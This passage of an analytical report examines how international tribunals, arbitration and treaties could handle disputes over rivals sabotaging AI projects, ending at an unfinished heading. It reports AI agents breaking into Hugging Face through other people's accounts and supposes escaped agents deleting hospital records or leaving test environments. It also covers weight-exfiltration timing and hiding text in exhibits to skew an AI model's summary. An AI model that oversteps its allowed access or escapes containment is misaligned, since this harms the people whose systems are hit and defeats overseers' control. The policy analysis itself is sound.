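The dispute over the chips in A's port comes closest to meeting these conditions. A detains the chips openly, can release them later and can pay for the delay. If both states belong to the WTO, its panels can hear the case, although A could block the ruling by appealing. A public refusal to provide an AI service is similar if a treaty guarantees access and names a tribunal.

Corrupting the data meets almost none of them. B does not know anything has happened, so it cannot ask anyone for a ruling. If A disables the site remotely, B sees the outage but may spend months identifying the operator. A duty to settle before acting would help B only if A obeyed it voluntarily, and A chooses a secret operation mainly to avoid settlement talks.

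Waiting also affects the two states very differently. By day 62 B has already lost its 60 days of work, and it can still claim compensation next year. A believes that it will lose its chance to stop the model on day 120. The three-month wait that the League required after a ruling would alone be longer than the time A has left. A rule that requires A to wait while the run continues makes it give up what it wants to protect, and a government that fears for its survival will probably disobey.

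That argument depends on A's fear being justified, however. A finished model is not yet a deployed weapon, and after day 120 the two governments could still negotiate over who may use the model and for what. A would find it easier to wait if B gave it some protection in the meantime, such as a promise not to hand the model to B's armed forces. Neither Article 33 nor Article 52 obliges B to make that promise.

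### Consent and the veto

States can accept the authority of the International Court of Justice in advance for legal disputes in general, but fewer than half have done so. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that currently accepts it in this way. The other four include the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers.

States that have consented to the Court's jurisdiction can limit or withdraw that consent when they expect a dispute. Australia excluded disputes over maritime boundaries in March 2002, two months before Timor-Leste became independent and could have sued it. Iran brought the *Oil Platforms* case under a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States. After Iran used that treaty again in 2018, the United States announced that it was ending the treaty. If B expected A to sue over its AI projects, B could exclude them from its acceptance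 before A filed a case. The WTO largely avoids this problem because every member accepts its panels by joining.

States have a duty to settle their disputes peacefully even when a court has no jurisdiction to hear them. In 1999 India shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft, and Pakistan sued at the International Court of Justice. The Court found in 2000 that it could not hear the case, because India's acceptance of its jurisdiction excluded disputes with Commonwealth members. It reminded both states that they still had to settle the matter peacefully, but it could not make them do so.

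The Security Council can recommend a method of settlement without the parties' consent. In April 1947 it recommended that Britain and Albania take the *Corfu Channel* dispute to the International Court of Justice. Britain did not vote because it was a party to the dispute. Albania then accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a letter, so the Court did not have to decide whether the recommendation alone could bind Albania.

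Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement. Permanent members have often ignored this rule. On July 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft over the Barents Sea, killing four of its crew. The two governments disagreed about where the aircraft had been, and the United States proposed that either an international commission of inquiry or the Court examine the dispute. Nine of the Council's eleven members voted in favour, but the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal instead of abstaining.

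The veto can also block enforcement of a judgment. Under Article 94 of the Charter, a state that wins before the Court may ask the Security Council to act if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua did so in October 1986, after the Court ruled that the United States owed it compensation. The United States vetoed the resolution, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991. If A had a veto and ignored a judgment over the ruined training run, B could still return to countermeasures under Article 52(4) of the Articles on State Responsibility.

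## Whether dispute settlement can keep pace with AI systems

Even if two states have both accepted a tribunal's authority, so that neither can block a case by refusing consent, the tribunal must still rule before the event it is meant to prevent. Whether it has time to do so depends on the dispute, because a training run lasts for months but someone can take a copy of a model's weights out of a building in hours.

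### How quickly tribunals can act

The International Court of Justice issued its fastest interim order in the *LaGrand* case. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers to death, and American officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. Arizona executed Karl LaGrand on February 24, 1999, and planned to execute his brother Walter on March 3. Germany filed its case at 7.30 p.m. in The Hague on March 2, about 27 hours before the execution, according to *Dissenting opinion of Judge Buergenthal*. The Court's vice-president met both governments at nine the next morning, and the Court issued its order that day. The Court had never before ordered interim measures on its own initiative without any other proceedings, according to the United Nations' *ICJ Calls on United States to Take Measures to Prevent Execution* (1999). Arizona executed Walter LaGrand later that day despite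 the order.

Other orders have taken longer. Ukraine asked the Court to halt Russia's invasion on February 26, 2022, and got an order 18 days later, on March 16. Timor-Leste waited 76 days, from December 17, 2013 to March 3, 2014, for the order about the papers Australia had taken from Timor-Leste's lawyer. That wait did limited harm because Australia had meanwhile promised to restrict access to the papers. Russia made no such promise and kept fighting. Final judgments take far longer than interim orders. In *LaGrand*, the judgment came in June 2001, more than two years after Germany filed.

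Companies can often get a temporary decision from an emergency arbitrator, a single person who acts before the full tribunal exists. Three of the main arbitration institutions set these deadlines:

- **International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), Paris.** Under the ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since June 1, its president normally appoints the arbitrator within two days. The order is due 15 days after the arbitrator receives the file.
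- **SCC Arbitration Institute, Stockholm.** The institute aims to appoint someone within 24 hours, and Daily Jus' *Clear Eyes, Fast Tracks* (2026) reports that it took no more than 12 in any 2025 case. The decision is due within five days.
- **Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC).** The arbitrator has 14 days from appointment, according to the SIAC (2025) rules.

All three institutions can extend their deadlines, but the one in Stockholm has mostly met its own. The SCC Arbitration Institute's *New SCC Practice Note on emergency arbitrator decisions 2023-2025* reports that arbitrators issued 80 percent of decisions on time and took 5.3 days on average. They granted only two of the 11 applications in full and three in part. In six cases, the applicant had not shown irreparable harm.

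A full award takes months even on the fastest track. The ICC's new "highly expedited" procedure gives the respondent 30 days to answer, after which the arbitrator has up to a week to hold a first meeting and three months to decide. The total is a little over four months, which is longer than the training run in the invented case. The ICC has dropped its six-month limit on final awards for ordinary cases, as CMS's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026* notes.

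These deadlines apply only to parties that have agreed to them. The ICC's emergency procedure excludes arbitration agreements based on a treaty, so an investor relying on an investment treaty could not use it. Stockholm accepts treaty-based emergency applications, but it received only two between 2023 and 2025. A and B would need to write similar deadlines into their own treaty.

### How quickly AI disputes develop

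Copying weights can be quick. At two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3 take up about 810 gigabytes, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in under two hours. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were active there for three days and generated about four recorded events a minute.

Finding out who was responsible took longer. OpenAI's staff linked their own test to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, nine days after the break-in began. Australia didn't learn about the Medicare break-in for 83 days. Even a fast tribunal can't rule until someone knows there is a dispute and whom to name in the claim.

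| Time | Dispute settlement | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | A request from the Court's president that the parties do nothing to undermine a later order | Copying weights over a fast connection |
| 1 to 3 days | *LaGrand* order: 1 day | Hugging Face break-in: 3 days |
| 5 to 18 days | Emergency arbitrators: 5 days in Stockholm, 14 in Singapore, 15 at the ICC; *Ukraine v. Russia* order: 18 days | Identifying the operator at Hugging Face: 9 days from the start |
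| 2 to 4 months | *Timor-Leste v. Australia* order: 76 days; fastest ICC award: a little over 4 months | A training run at ByteDance: 3 months; discovery of the Medicare break-in: 83 days; the run in State B: 120 days |
| Years | Investment award: commonly 3 to 5 years | Building a very large data centre: 2 to 3 years |

### State A with 60 days left

On day 60, A knows whom it is dealing with and what it fears, so it can start proceedings immediately. The table shows when A would get a decision at the speeds above, allowing one day for the appointment in Stockholm and Singapore and two at the ICC. The arbitration deadlines would apply only if A and B had adopted them by treaty.

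| Procedure | Decision if A files on day 60 | Decision if the two states first talk for 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm emergency deadline | Day 66 | Day 80 |
| Singapore emergency deadline | Day 75 | Day 89 |
| ICC emergency deadline | Day 77 | Day 91 |
| International Court of Justice, as fast as for Ukraine | Day 78 | Day 92 |
| International Court of Justice, as slow as for Timor-Leste | Day 136 | Day 150 |
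| Fastest ICC award | About day 188 | About day 202 |

A therefore has time for talks and an interim order, but not for a final ruling. A sensible order of steps would be:

- **Day 60.** A tells B what it fears, proposes talks and asks B to keep the model away from its armed forces for now. It can lawfully hold the chips in its port if its export licensing law and its treaties allow that.
- **Days 61 to 67.** Officials and engineers from both states meet. B may be able to show that the model is less dangerous than A thinks, or offer a promise about who will use it.
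- **Day 67.** If B refuses to discuss the matter, A files its case and requests interim measures. The Court's president can ask both states for restraint within a day or so.
- **Day 85.** If the Court is as quick as it was for Ukraine, it issues its order with 35 days to spare.

A loses little by waiting until day 85. If A could destroy the run and its saved copies on day 60, it could probably do the same on day 85, and the company would lose 85 days of work instead of 60. Giving notice hurts A more than waiting does, because a warned company can improve its security and store copies elsewhere. A government that expects this will be tempted to act in secret. But on the facts A has, bombing or disabling the site would be unlawful on day 60 too, so a court would not treat the lost chance as the loss of a right.

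A's main legal problem is that no general rule forbids B's company to train a powerful model. To get an interim order, A must show that it plausibly has a right that needs protection and that irreparable harm could occur before the final judgment, so the Court could act quickly and still refuse to stop the run. A's chances would be much better if B had promised in a treaty to limit or announce such runs.

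A also has more time if it raises the dispute earlier. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, and the construction is visible in satellite images. If A objected when construction began, even a slow tribunal might rule before any training started, although A would know less about what the company planned to do there.

### Weights that leave within hours

Now suppose that on day 60 A starts copying the half-trained weights over a fast connection. The copying takes about two hours. Even if the company's engineers notice immediately and B files its case within minutes, an order from the International Court of Justice would not arrive until the next day if the Court matched its fastest ever.

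A later order could still forbid A to pass the copy to its developers, but B could hardly check whether A obeyed. The company also could not take the thief to an emergency arbitrator, because the thief has not agreed to arbitrate with it. It could use one only against a party it has a contract with, such as a cloud provider that refuses to preserve its records.

The company has to protect the weights itself, and it can slow the theft. In 2025 Anthropic began limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that copying a large model takes long enough that staff may notice. If the company in B limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying 810 gigabytes would take seven and a half days. A Stockholm emergency arbitrator could rule within that time, but the engineers would need only minutes to cut the connection. Smaller models would still take less time to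 copy, and the limit does not stop someone from physically removing a drive.

### An attack that lasts three days

The Hugging Face break-in began on Saturday, July 11, and ended on Monday, July 13. Suppose Hugging Face had an arbitration agreement with OpenAI and knew on Saturday that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Stockholm's arbitration institute monitors its emergency inbox at weekends, so Hugging Face could have had an arbitrator by Sunday and a decision by Friday, July 17, four days after the break-in ended. Under the ICC's deadlines, the decision could have come as late as July 28.

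SIAC also offers a faster order, which the arbitrator can make without hearing the other side. Steptoe's *SIAC Rules 2025* explains that the arbitrator must decide on it within 24 hours. Allowing a day for the appointment, Hugging Face could have had that order on Monday if it had known who the operator was. It did not know until July 20, so the order would have come on about July 22. By then OpenAI knew what its agents had done and was cooperating, so calling the company was more useful than getting an order against it.

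But the relevant period can be longer than a single break-in. An alert had pointed OpenAI's staff to this kind of test on June 27, 14 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An emergency arbitrator in Stockholm could have ordered safer testing within those two weeks if somebody entitled to complain had known about the alert, but nobody outside the company did.

A duty to seek settlement first is reasonable for disputes about planned data centres, chip shipments and most training runs. It is unreasonable while a victim's model weights are being stolen or AI agents are deleting its files, unless the victim may protect itself first. The harder problem is preventing rivals from misusing that right to protect themselves.

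### A standstill that begins on notice

The Court already has a weak form of standstill. While a request for interim measures is pending, its president may call on the parties to act so that any later order can still take effect. The ICJ records that in *LaGrand* the vice-president did this in a letter to the United States on March 2, the day Germany filed. A treaty between A and B could impose binding limits as soon as one state notified the other of a dispute.

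American procurement law shows that pausing work during a dispute can work well when the decision has a deadline, but also that competitors can use the pause to hold up a rival. When a losing bidder protests against a federal contract in time, work on the contract generally has to stop until the Government Accountability Office decides, which it must do within 100 days. In April 2021 Blue Origin protested against NASA's choice of SpaceX to build a lunar lander. NASA told SpaceX to stop work on the contract, and the office rejected the protest on July 30, after 95 days. SpaceX kept developing its rocket with its own money during the pause.

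A could use a standstill in the same way. If a notice stopped training, A could send one whenever a company in B started a large run, and each false alarm would delay its rival. If a notice only stopped A from sabotaging the run, B could agree to talks and prolong them until day 120.

One answer is a standstill in which A does not interfere with the training run, and B continues training but does not deploy the model or give it to its armed forces. B would lose almost nothing before day 120, so even an order as slow as Timor-Leste's could come in time. A would still need some way to check that B was not secretly using the model.

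If the standstill stops training, A should have to deposit money to cover B's losses. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3 would cost about $790,000 a day, or $16.5 million over three weeks. Pausing a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. Those sums might deter a company from filing frivolous notices, but a government that fears for its survival would pay them. The treaty would also have to allow only one notice per training run, unless new evidence appeared, and end the standstill on a fixed date.

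### Pauses agreed in advance

A and B could instead agree before any dispute arises that certain events will trigger a short pause. For example, if a model appeared to have copied itself out of its test environment, a training run might stop for 72 hours while engineers investigated. Training runs are well suited to this because they can restart from a saved copy within minutes, so a pause would do little more than leave chips idle.

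The trigger is the weak point, because if a suspicious intrusion could stop B's run, A could cause one. Ten false alarms of three days each would add 30 days to a 120-day run. The agreement could cap the total pause time at, say, ten days per run, and a state that deliberately caused an alarm could lose the right to request further pauses. B could also cheat by moving a saved copy to another site and continuing the run there during the pause.

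### A standing technical panel

Tribunals lose time because the parties must first choose the members, who must then learn the facts. Large construction projects often avoid this by appointing a dispute board at the start. Under widely used contracts published by FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, the board visits the site regularly and normally decides a dispute within 84 days. Both sides must follow the decision immediately, even if one later goes to arbitration.

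A panel for AI disputes could work faster if it answered only narrow factual questions. It might examine whether an intruder altered a saved copy, a run crossed an agreed limit, or an outage was an ordinary hardware fault. Its findings could give a court reliable evidence, though the panel could not decide whether A was legally responsible for the operator. If A and B also gave the panel power to issue binding orders, its existence might trigger Article 52's limit on countermeasures once a tribunal can act.

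Both states could misuse the panel. State A might request inspections mainly to learn how the company trains its models. State B might delay by challenging the panel's members or arguing over which rooms they may enter. A treaty could limit the panel to a short public finding, keep its working papers from both governments, and name a neutral chair who can act alone if a member fails to appear within 24 hours. If State B refused access, the panel could extend a standstill or draw conclusions from the refusal. These rules would not stop an intelligence service from trying to recruit a panel member.

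### Orders within 24 hours

The Singapore order, issued without notice to the other party, directs that party not to frustrate the purpose of the emergency application. A company might use it to stop a former contractor from deleting records or passing on model weights before the arbitrator can hear both sides. The ICC introduced a similar order in its 2026 rules, though without a 24-hour deadline. The ICC (2026) reports that it has handled 287 emergency applications since 2012, so its arbitrators have experience with urgent cases, if not with this type of order.

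An applicant that appears alone can exaggerate the danger or leave out inconvenient facts. To limit the harm, the Singapore rules require the applicant to send the other side all the case papers within 12 hours of receiving the order from SIAC, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *SIAC Rules 2025* (2025). If the applicant doesn't, the order lapses three days after its date. Even if it does, the order expires after 14 days. At the ICC, the arbitrator must hear the other parties immediately after making the order and can then change it. The arbitrator can also require security in the emergency order that follows.

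If a false claim kept a new model off the market for even 14 days, a rival might launch first. The 24-hour procedure should therefore allow only orders that preserve evidence or prevent the transfer of a disputed copy, which are harder to abuse than orders that stop training or deployment.

States need a further safeguard against late applications. In *LaGrand*, the United States objected to an order without a hearing, and Judge Schwebel, the Court's American president, pointed out that Germany could have filed much earlier. A state that has known about a run for months should not be able to wait until day 119 and demand that a judge stop it overnight. State A would therefore have to show when it learned of the danger.

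### Protection first, review afterwards

B's company can already disconnect and repair its own machines without anyone's permission. A treaty between A and B could also allow a state to take limited action outside its own networks when waiting would cause serious damage, and require a panel to review the action afterward.

For example, if agents in A were deleting hospital records in B, B might interrupt the servers they were using. The treaty could require B to preserve all data on those servers, inform A and the panel within 24 hours, and restore the servers after 72 hours unless the panel agreed to an extension. B would pay for the damage if it had chosen the wrong machines. B could plausibly make that mistake, since the agents at Hugging Face worked through other people's accounts.

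A will try to describe its own plans as self-protection, so the rule must require harm that is already happening or an intrusion that is under way, and exclude fear of what a finished model might do. Without a limit on renewals, B could also extend a 72-hour interruption to 60 days by imposing 20 in a row.

The review must also take place. States already have to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, but the Council seldom decides whether they were justified. If no one rules on B's interruption, B can call almost anything urgent. One solution is to let the permission expire automatically unless the panel confirms it, giving B a reason to cooperate with the review and A no reason to obstruct it.

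### AI-assisted arbitration

Arbitral institutions offer only limited automation despite the speed of AI systems. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties that agree to a decision based only on documents. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the decision. Guidance from the Stockholm institute and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators in London lets arbitrators use AI for support but not delegate the decision to it.

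AI could save arbitrators the most time on large case files. In one emergency investment case in Stockholm, the parties filed four submissions totalling 115 pages, along with 132 factual and 90 legal exhibits, and the arbitrator asked for a higher fee because there was so much work. A dispute about AI agents could involve far more material. The agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, which no arbitrator could read in five days without help.

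But reading is only part of the delay, because the parties must still learn about the dispute, agree to a tribunal, find reliable evidence and have a chance to reply. A model could sort the Medicare portal's records in minutes, but only after somebody discovered the break-in. Faster drafting would also do little to persuade Russia or Arizona to follow an order.

The technology also makes new forms of abuse possible. A party could flood the file with irrelevant documents because it knows a model will read them, or hide text in an exhibit to influence the model's summary. The model may also come from a company with an interest in the result, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. If a company in B sued OpenAI, it could reasonably refuse to let an OpenAI model summarise the evidence.

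In the hypothetical case, AI would be most useful for sorting logs and comparing saved copies. Both sides should be able to inspect the method and run another developer's model on the same files. The arbitrators would still have to check any passage the outcome depended on.

### Automated countermeasures

Some governments may decide that even a 24-hour order is too slow and let software respond to intrusions automatically. Margulies (2020) makes the most detailed case for this in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, arguing that the law should not always require a pause between an attack and the response, because a delay of hours or even minutes could leave a state unable to save its critical infrastructure. A state could test its defences in advance and program its software to recognise an attack that those defences would not stop.

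Margulies does not want software to respond to everything this way. If B's officials find malicious emails that have not yet done damage, they have time to warn staff and check the network, so he considers force unnecessary. He also accepts that a countermeasure should normally be temporary and reversible. Flooding a network with traffic can meet these conditions because it leaves data and software intact, but he points out that an operator could continue it for months. An automated measure would therefore need a built-in time limit.

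Margulies would give states some leeway when their response does not exactly match the injury, as the arbitrators did in the dispute over Pan Am's flights. In return, states would have to, as far as feasible, map the rival's networks beforehand, use several methods to check each decision, help repair unintended damage, and have independent reviewers examine how the software performed. He acknowledges that a duty to take these precautions outside war is still emerging.

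The duty to map networks could make a crisis more likely. In one of Margulies's examples, state A hides software in state B's government networks, where it watches for an attack and can launch a matching response. Margulies thinks this access helps the software identify the real attacker, and he would require it wherever feasible. But the African Union regards any unauthorised access as a breach of sovereignty. If B finds the software, it also cannot tell whether A installed it to respond to an attack or to start one.

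Checking a decision with several methods is sensible, and Margulies cites the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which software relied on a single faulty sensor. The comparison is limited because an aircraft's sensors measure the same physical fact and nobody is trying to deceive them. An attacker can plant clues for several systems at once, and systems trained on the same intelligence reports may make the same error. Margulies also warns that software trained on skewed data could wrongly attribute an attack to a familiar suspect such as Iran.

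### Machines that escalate against each other

Two automated systems could also turn a small incident into a large one before any official knew about it. Suppose an escaped agent in A interrupts a server in B for an hour. B's software attributes the interruption to A and interrupts one of A's systems for slightly longer. A's software classifies this as an unprovoked attack and responds in the same way. If each response is 20 percent longer than the last interruption, the tenth response lasts more than six hours. At one response per minute, the two states reach that point in ten minutes, and each believes it is the victim and has stayed within a reasonable margin.

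Financial markets have had a similar problem. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. An exchange's safety system then stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The pause worked because everyone trading that contract had to use the same exchange, whereas A and B have no common operator that could stop them both.

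Rival states could still agree that their systems will respond at most once to an incident and then wait for a person. Each would have to trust that the other's software will wait, which is difficult to verify. A state that limits its automation to its own networks reduces the danger without anyone's agreement, because the rival sees no response to answer. Software can also isolate a server without identifying the attacker. A countermeasure is lawful only against the state responsible, so software that took one would have to identify that state correctly.

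### Decisions that people must make

Software can therefore disconnect machines, block traffic and preserve evidence on its own. People should decide whether a state is responsible and whether to act outside the victim's networks. They should also approve any use of force, any irreversible measure and any extension of a temporary one. Even the urgent procedure in Article 52 requires the victim to demand that the other state stop, and a government should know it is making that demand.

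The case for human control is strongest when force is involved. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) accepts that AI may help to detect an approaching attack, but doubts that programmers could translate necessity and proportionality into code, because both depend heavily on context. For example, an official might know that B's foreign minister has just offered to switch off the servers, which would make a strike unnecessary, but a program that monitors network traffic would not detect the offer.

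The legality of an armed response also depends on its timing. Roscini explains that a state may use force to stop an attack in progress or prevent further attacks in the same campaign. Once the attack is over and no more are foreseeable, a delayed armed response is an unlawful reprisal. If hostile agents finish their work in an hour, B's software might still be preparing a response as the right to use force expires. To determine whether B may still use force, someone has to judge whether another attack is coming.

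A person overseeing an automated system needs enough time and information to disagree with it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. Margulies notes that people tend to trust automated systems too much, so an officer who gets 30 seconds to press a button may approve whatever the software recommends.

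B can give its officials more time by preparing before an attack. If the company keeps clean copies of its run offline, it may lose hours of computing to an intrusion instead of 60 days of work. B's government can then find out who was responsible, demand that A stop, and bring the dispute before a tribunal before deciding whether to respond.

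## Writing and enforcing new rules between rivals

A tribunal can apply only rules that bind the states before it, and no treaty yet specifically forbids State A to sabotage State B's AI projects. If A and B decide to write one, they must settle which acts to ban, which sites to protect, how to bind companies and which exceptions to allow. They must also give each government a reason to obey when it would rather not.

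### Which acts to ban

The broadest draft would ban every coercive act against the other side's AI systems. It would cover new methods as they emerge, but it would also forbid export controls, which neither state is likely to give up. The United States restricted remote access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026, three days before its president met China's, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

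A narrower draft would ban acts that destroy, disable or corrupt an AI system. It should name training data and saved copies, because governments disagree about whether deleting or altering data breaks existing law. Defining the acts by their effects would avoid a list of techniques that would soon be out of date.

Copying weights is harder to ban. Both states spy, so a ban on all copying would probably fail within months and discredit the rest of the treaty. The drafters could instead forbid each state to publish copied weights or give them to its own developers, much as the United States and China promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets for their companies. The state whose weights were copied has a better chance of noticing a breach of that rule, since it can examine a published model or a competitor's product.

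### Which targets to protect

**Safety systems** test models, detect agents leaving their test environment and shut those agents down. If A disables B's safety systems, escaped agents may end up in A's networks, so both states gain from protecting these systems without exception. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other means they used to check each other's compliance. B could abuse the rule by calling a whole training cluster a safety system, so the rule should protect only equipment that B has declared and keeps separate.

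The rules would need to protect the power and cooling of AI sites. Otherwise, a rival could shut down a site by cutting its electricity and claim that it never touched an AI system. Doing so may also cut off hospitals on the same lines. But armed forces will resist a rule that still applies in war, because parts of a power grid can then be lawful targets.

Banks and hospitals depend on civilian cloud services, but B might move military work into a building the treaty protects. The treaty could protect the building only as long as B keeps military work out of it. Teng, a Chinese expert quoted by China Daily, includes protecting critical infrastructure among the few areas where the United States and China could cooperate.

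A will be least willing to protect B's **training sites**, because they are what it fears. India and Pakistan faced a similar problem with nuclear plants. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January 1. Their agreement has no inspectors or tribunal, and neither government can be sure that the other's list is complete. Fear of radioactive fallout also gives both governments a reason to comply that A would not have with data centres. But a list would reveal little about B, because satellites can already see the largest sites. If the treaty protected only listed sites, B would also have a reason to declare them.

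### Binding companies

Treaties usually bind states and require them to control their companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make the banned acts crimes for people and companies on its territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further by making each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, even when a private company carries them out, and requiring the state to authorise and supervise them.

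A similar rule for AI would make A responsible for its contractors' agents even when the agents exceeded their instructions. It would also make governments pay for damage by escaped agents they knew nothing about. That would push them to supervise developers more closely, but a government with many large developers would be slow to accept that liability.

Companies can also bind themselves by contract. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing companies signed a safety agreement with trade unions that allowed either side to go to arbitration. One company paid $2.3 million in 2018 to settle one such case. AI developers could sign a similar agreement not to enter, damage or copy one another's systems. An injured company could then use emergency arbitration against a competitor it otherwise has no contract with.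 The agreement could not stop a government from ordering a company to break it, and developers that refused to sign would not be bound by it.

Existing pledges are weaker. In the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of 2018, 34 technology companies, including Microsoft, promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises. The promise covers sabotage of a rival developer fairly well, if the developer counts as innocent, but the accord has no tribunal or penalty. In Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to protect their own unreleased weights, among other safety measures, but did not promise to leave other companies' weights alone.

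### Which exceptions to allow

| Exception | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Export licensing, court orders and criminal seizures at home | Neither state would sign without it | A could use it to hold chips for years |
| Consent | B may want help in shutting down a model it has lost control of | A might extract consent by threats |
| Brief action to stop an attack in progress | Files may disappear before any panel can meet | A will describe a planned attack as an urgent defence |
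| Self-defence and Security Council authorisation | The UN Charter prevails over the treaty anyway | A may stretch self-defence to cover its fear of a finished model |
| A project that endangers other states | A might otherwise have to watch a disaster develop | The accuser judges the danger, at least at first |

The first four are hard to avoid, and time limits and later review can reduce the abuse. The last could swallow the whole rule. A core text without it might read:

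1. Neither state will destroy, disable or corrupt a listed AI site of the other, its data, its saved copies or its power supply, or help anyone else to do so.
2. Neither will interfere with declared safety systems in any circumstances.
3. Neither will publish copied weights or pass them to a developer.
4. Each will make these acts crimes, and will compensate the other for damage done by companies and AI agents operating from its territory.
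5. Each may still control its own exports, enforce its criminal law and stop an attack in progress for up to 72 hours.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have started with something much smaller. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, each government published its own account. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a communication channel for incidents, but Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that it did not define an incident.

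*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has almost the same content but calls the technology AI. The ministry adds that the two armed forces want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government mentions sabotage, stolen weights or attacks on data centres in its passage on AI.

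Washington had first proposed alerts about AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the channel in a speech on November 10. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that either country could use it to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

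As described, the channel is for a government whose own model has gone wrong. If an escaped agent from A disabled B's site, A could use the channel to explain before B retaliated. A Chinese scholar cited by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one side could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. But the channel does not oblige A to admit to sabotage, and a government that had ordered an attack could use it to falsely claim that its model had malfunctioned.

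In a more useful clause from 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of unexplained nuclear incidents and of signs of interference with their missile warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar clause on signs of interference with major AI sites would let B report an outage without first accusing anyone.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Frudd's (2026) *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* reports that Trump later spoke of "joint guardrails". Bessent described the most specific result on November 20, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without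 a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

Bessent's formula would cover an automated missile strike on a data centre but not one that an officer ordered, and a small act of automated sabotage might not count as a major operation. According to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), the summit's wider documents dealt with trade, connectivity and innovation, and a joint declaration by the United States, China and Russia dealt with nuclear risks.

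A treaty with inspectors and a tribunal is a long way off. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, insists that the dialogue must not drift towards "global governance", Stan reports. The choice of delegates can also cause trouble. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a 2024 meeting in Geneva to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. A short bilateral text that protects safety systems and requires notice of interference would fit what both governments say they want.

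### A draft treaty that permits sabotage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, wants a treaty that would allow sabotage in some cases. Its Technical Governance Team set out the proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a fixed amount of computing, tracks AI chips and checks how their owners use them.

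Its article on protective actions closely follows the one on the If Anyone Builds It website. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action. A member with a complaint, including one about misuse of protective actions, would take it first to the other member and then to the treaty's executive council.

This would deter cheating more strongly than a treaty that offers only talks. But A could act on its own reading of the evidence, and B's run would be gone before the council reviewed the decision. A promise not to retaliate is hardest to keep when the victim thinks the evidence was wrong. The drafters would do better to require the council's approval first, unless the danger was only hours away.

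Other proposals set red lines, which are things that no AI system may do or that nobody may do with AI. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wanted to rule out systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, or that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and experts called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The United States rejects global rules, so an agreement by then is very unlikely.

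Red lines, which restrict the AI project itself, work best together with a ban on rivals sabotaging it, because an agreed limit would give one rival a legal claim against another's training run before the run ends.

| Instrument | Status | What it covers | Sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan agreement, 1988 | Binding | Attacks on nuclear installations | Not covered, but a usable model |
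| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Binding | Notice of nuclear incidents and of interference with warning systems | Not covered, but a usable model |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | Agreed, with few public details | Notice of AI incidents | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Described by officials | Human involvement in major military operations | Not mentioned |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Proposal | Limits on training and research | Permitted against violators |
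| Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2018 | Company pledge | Helping governments attack innocent people and businesses | Partly covered |

### Detecting a breach and proving it

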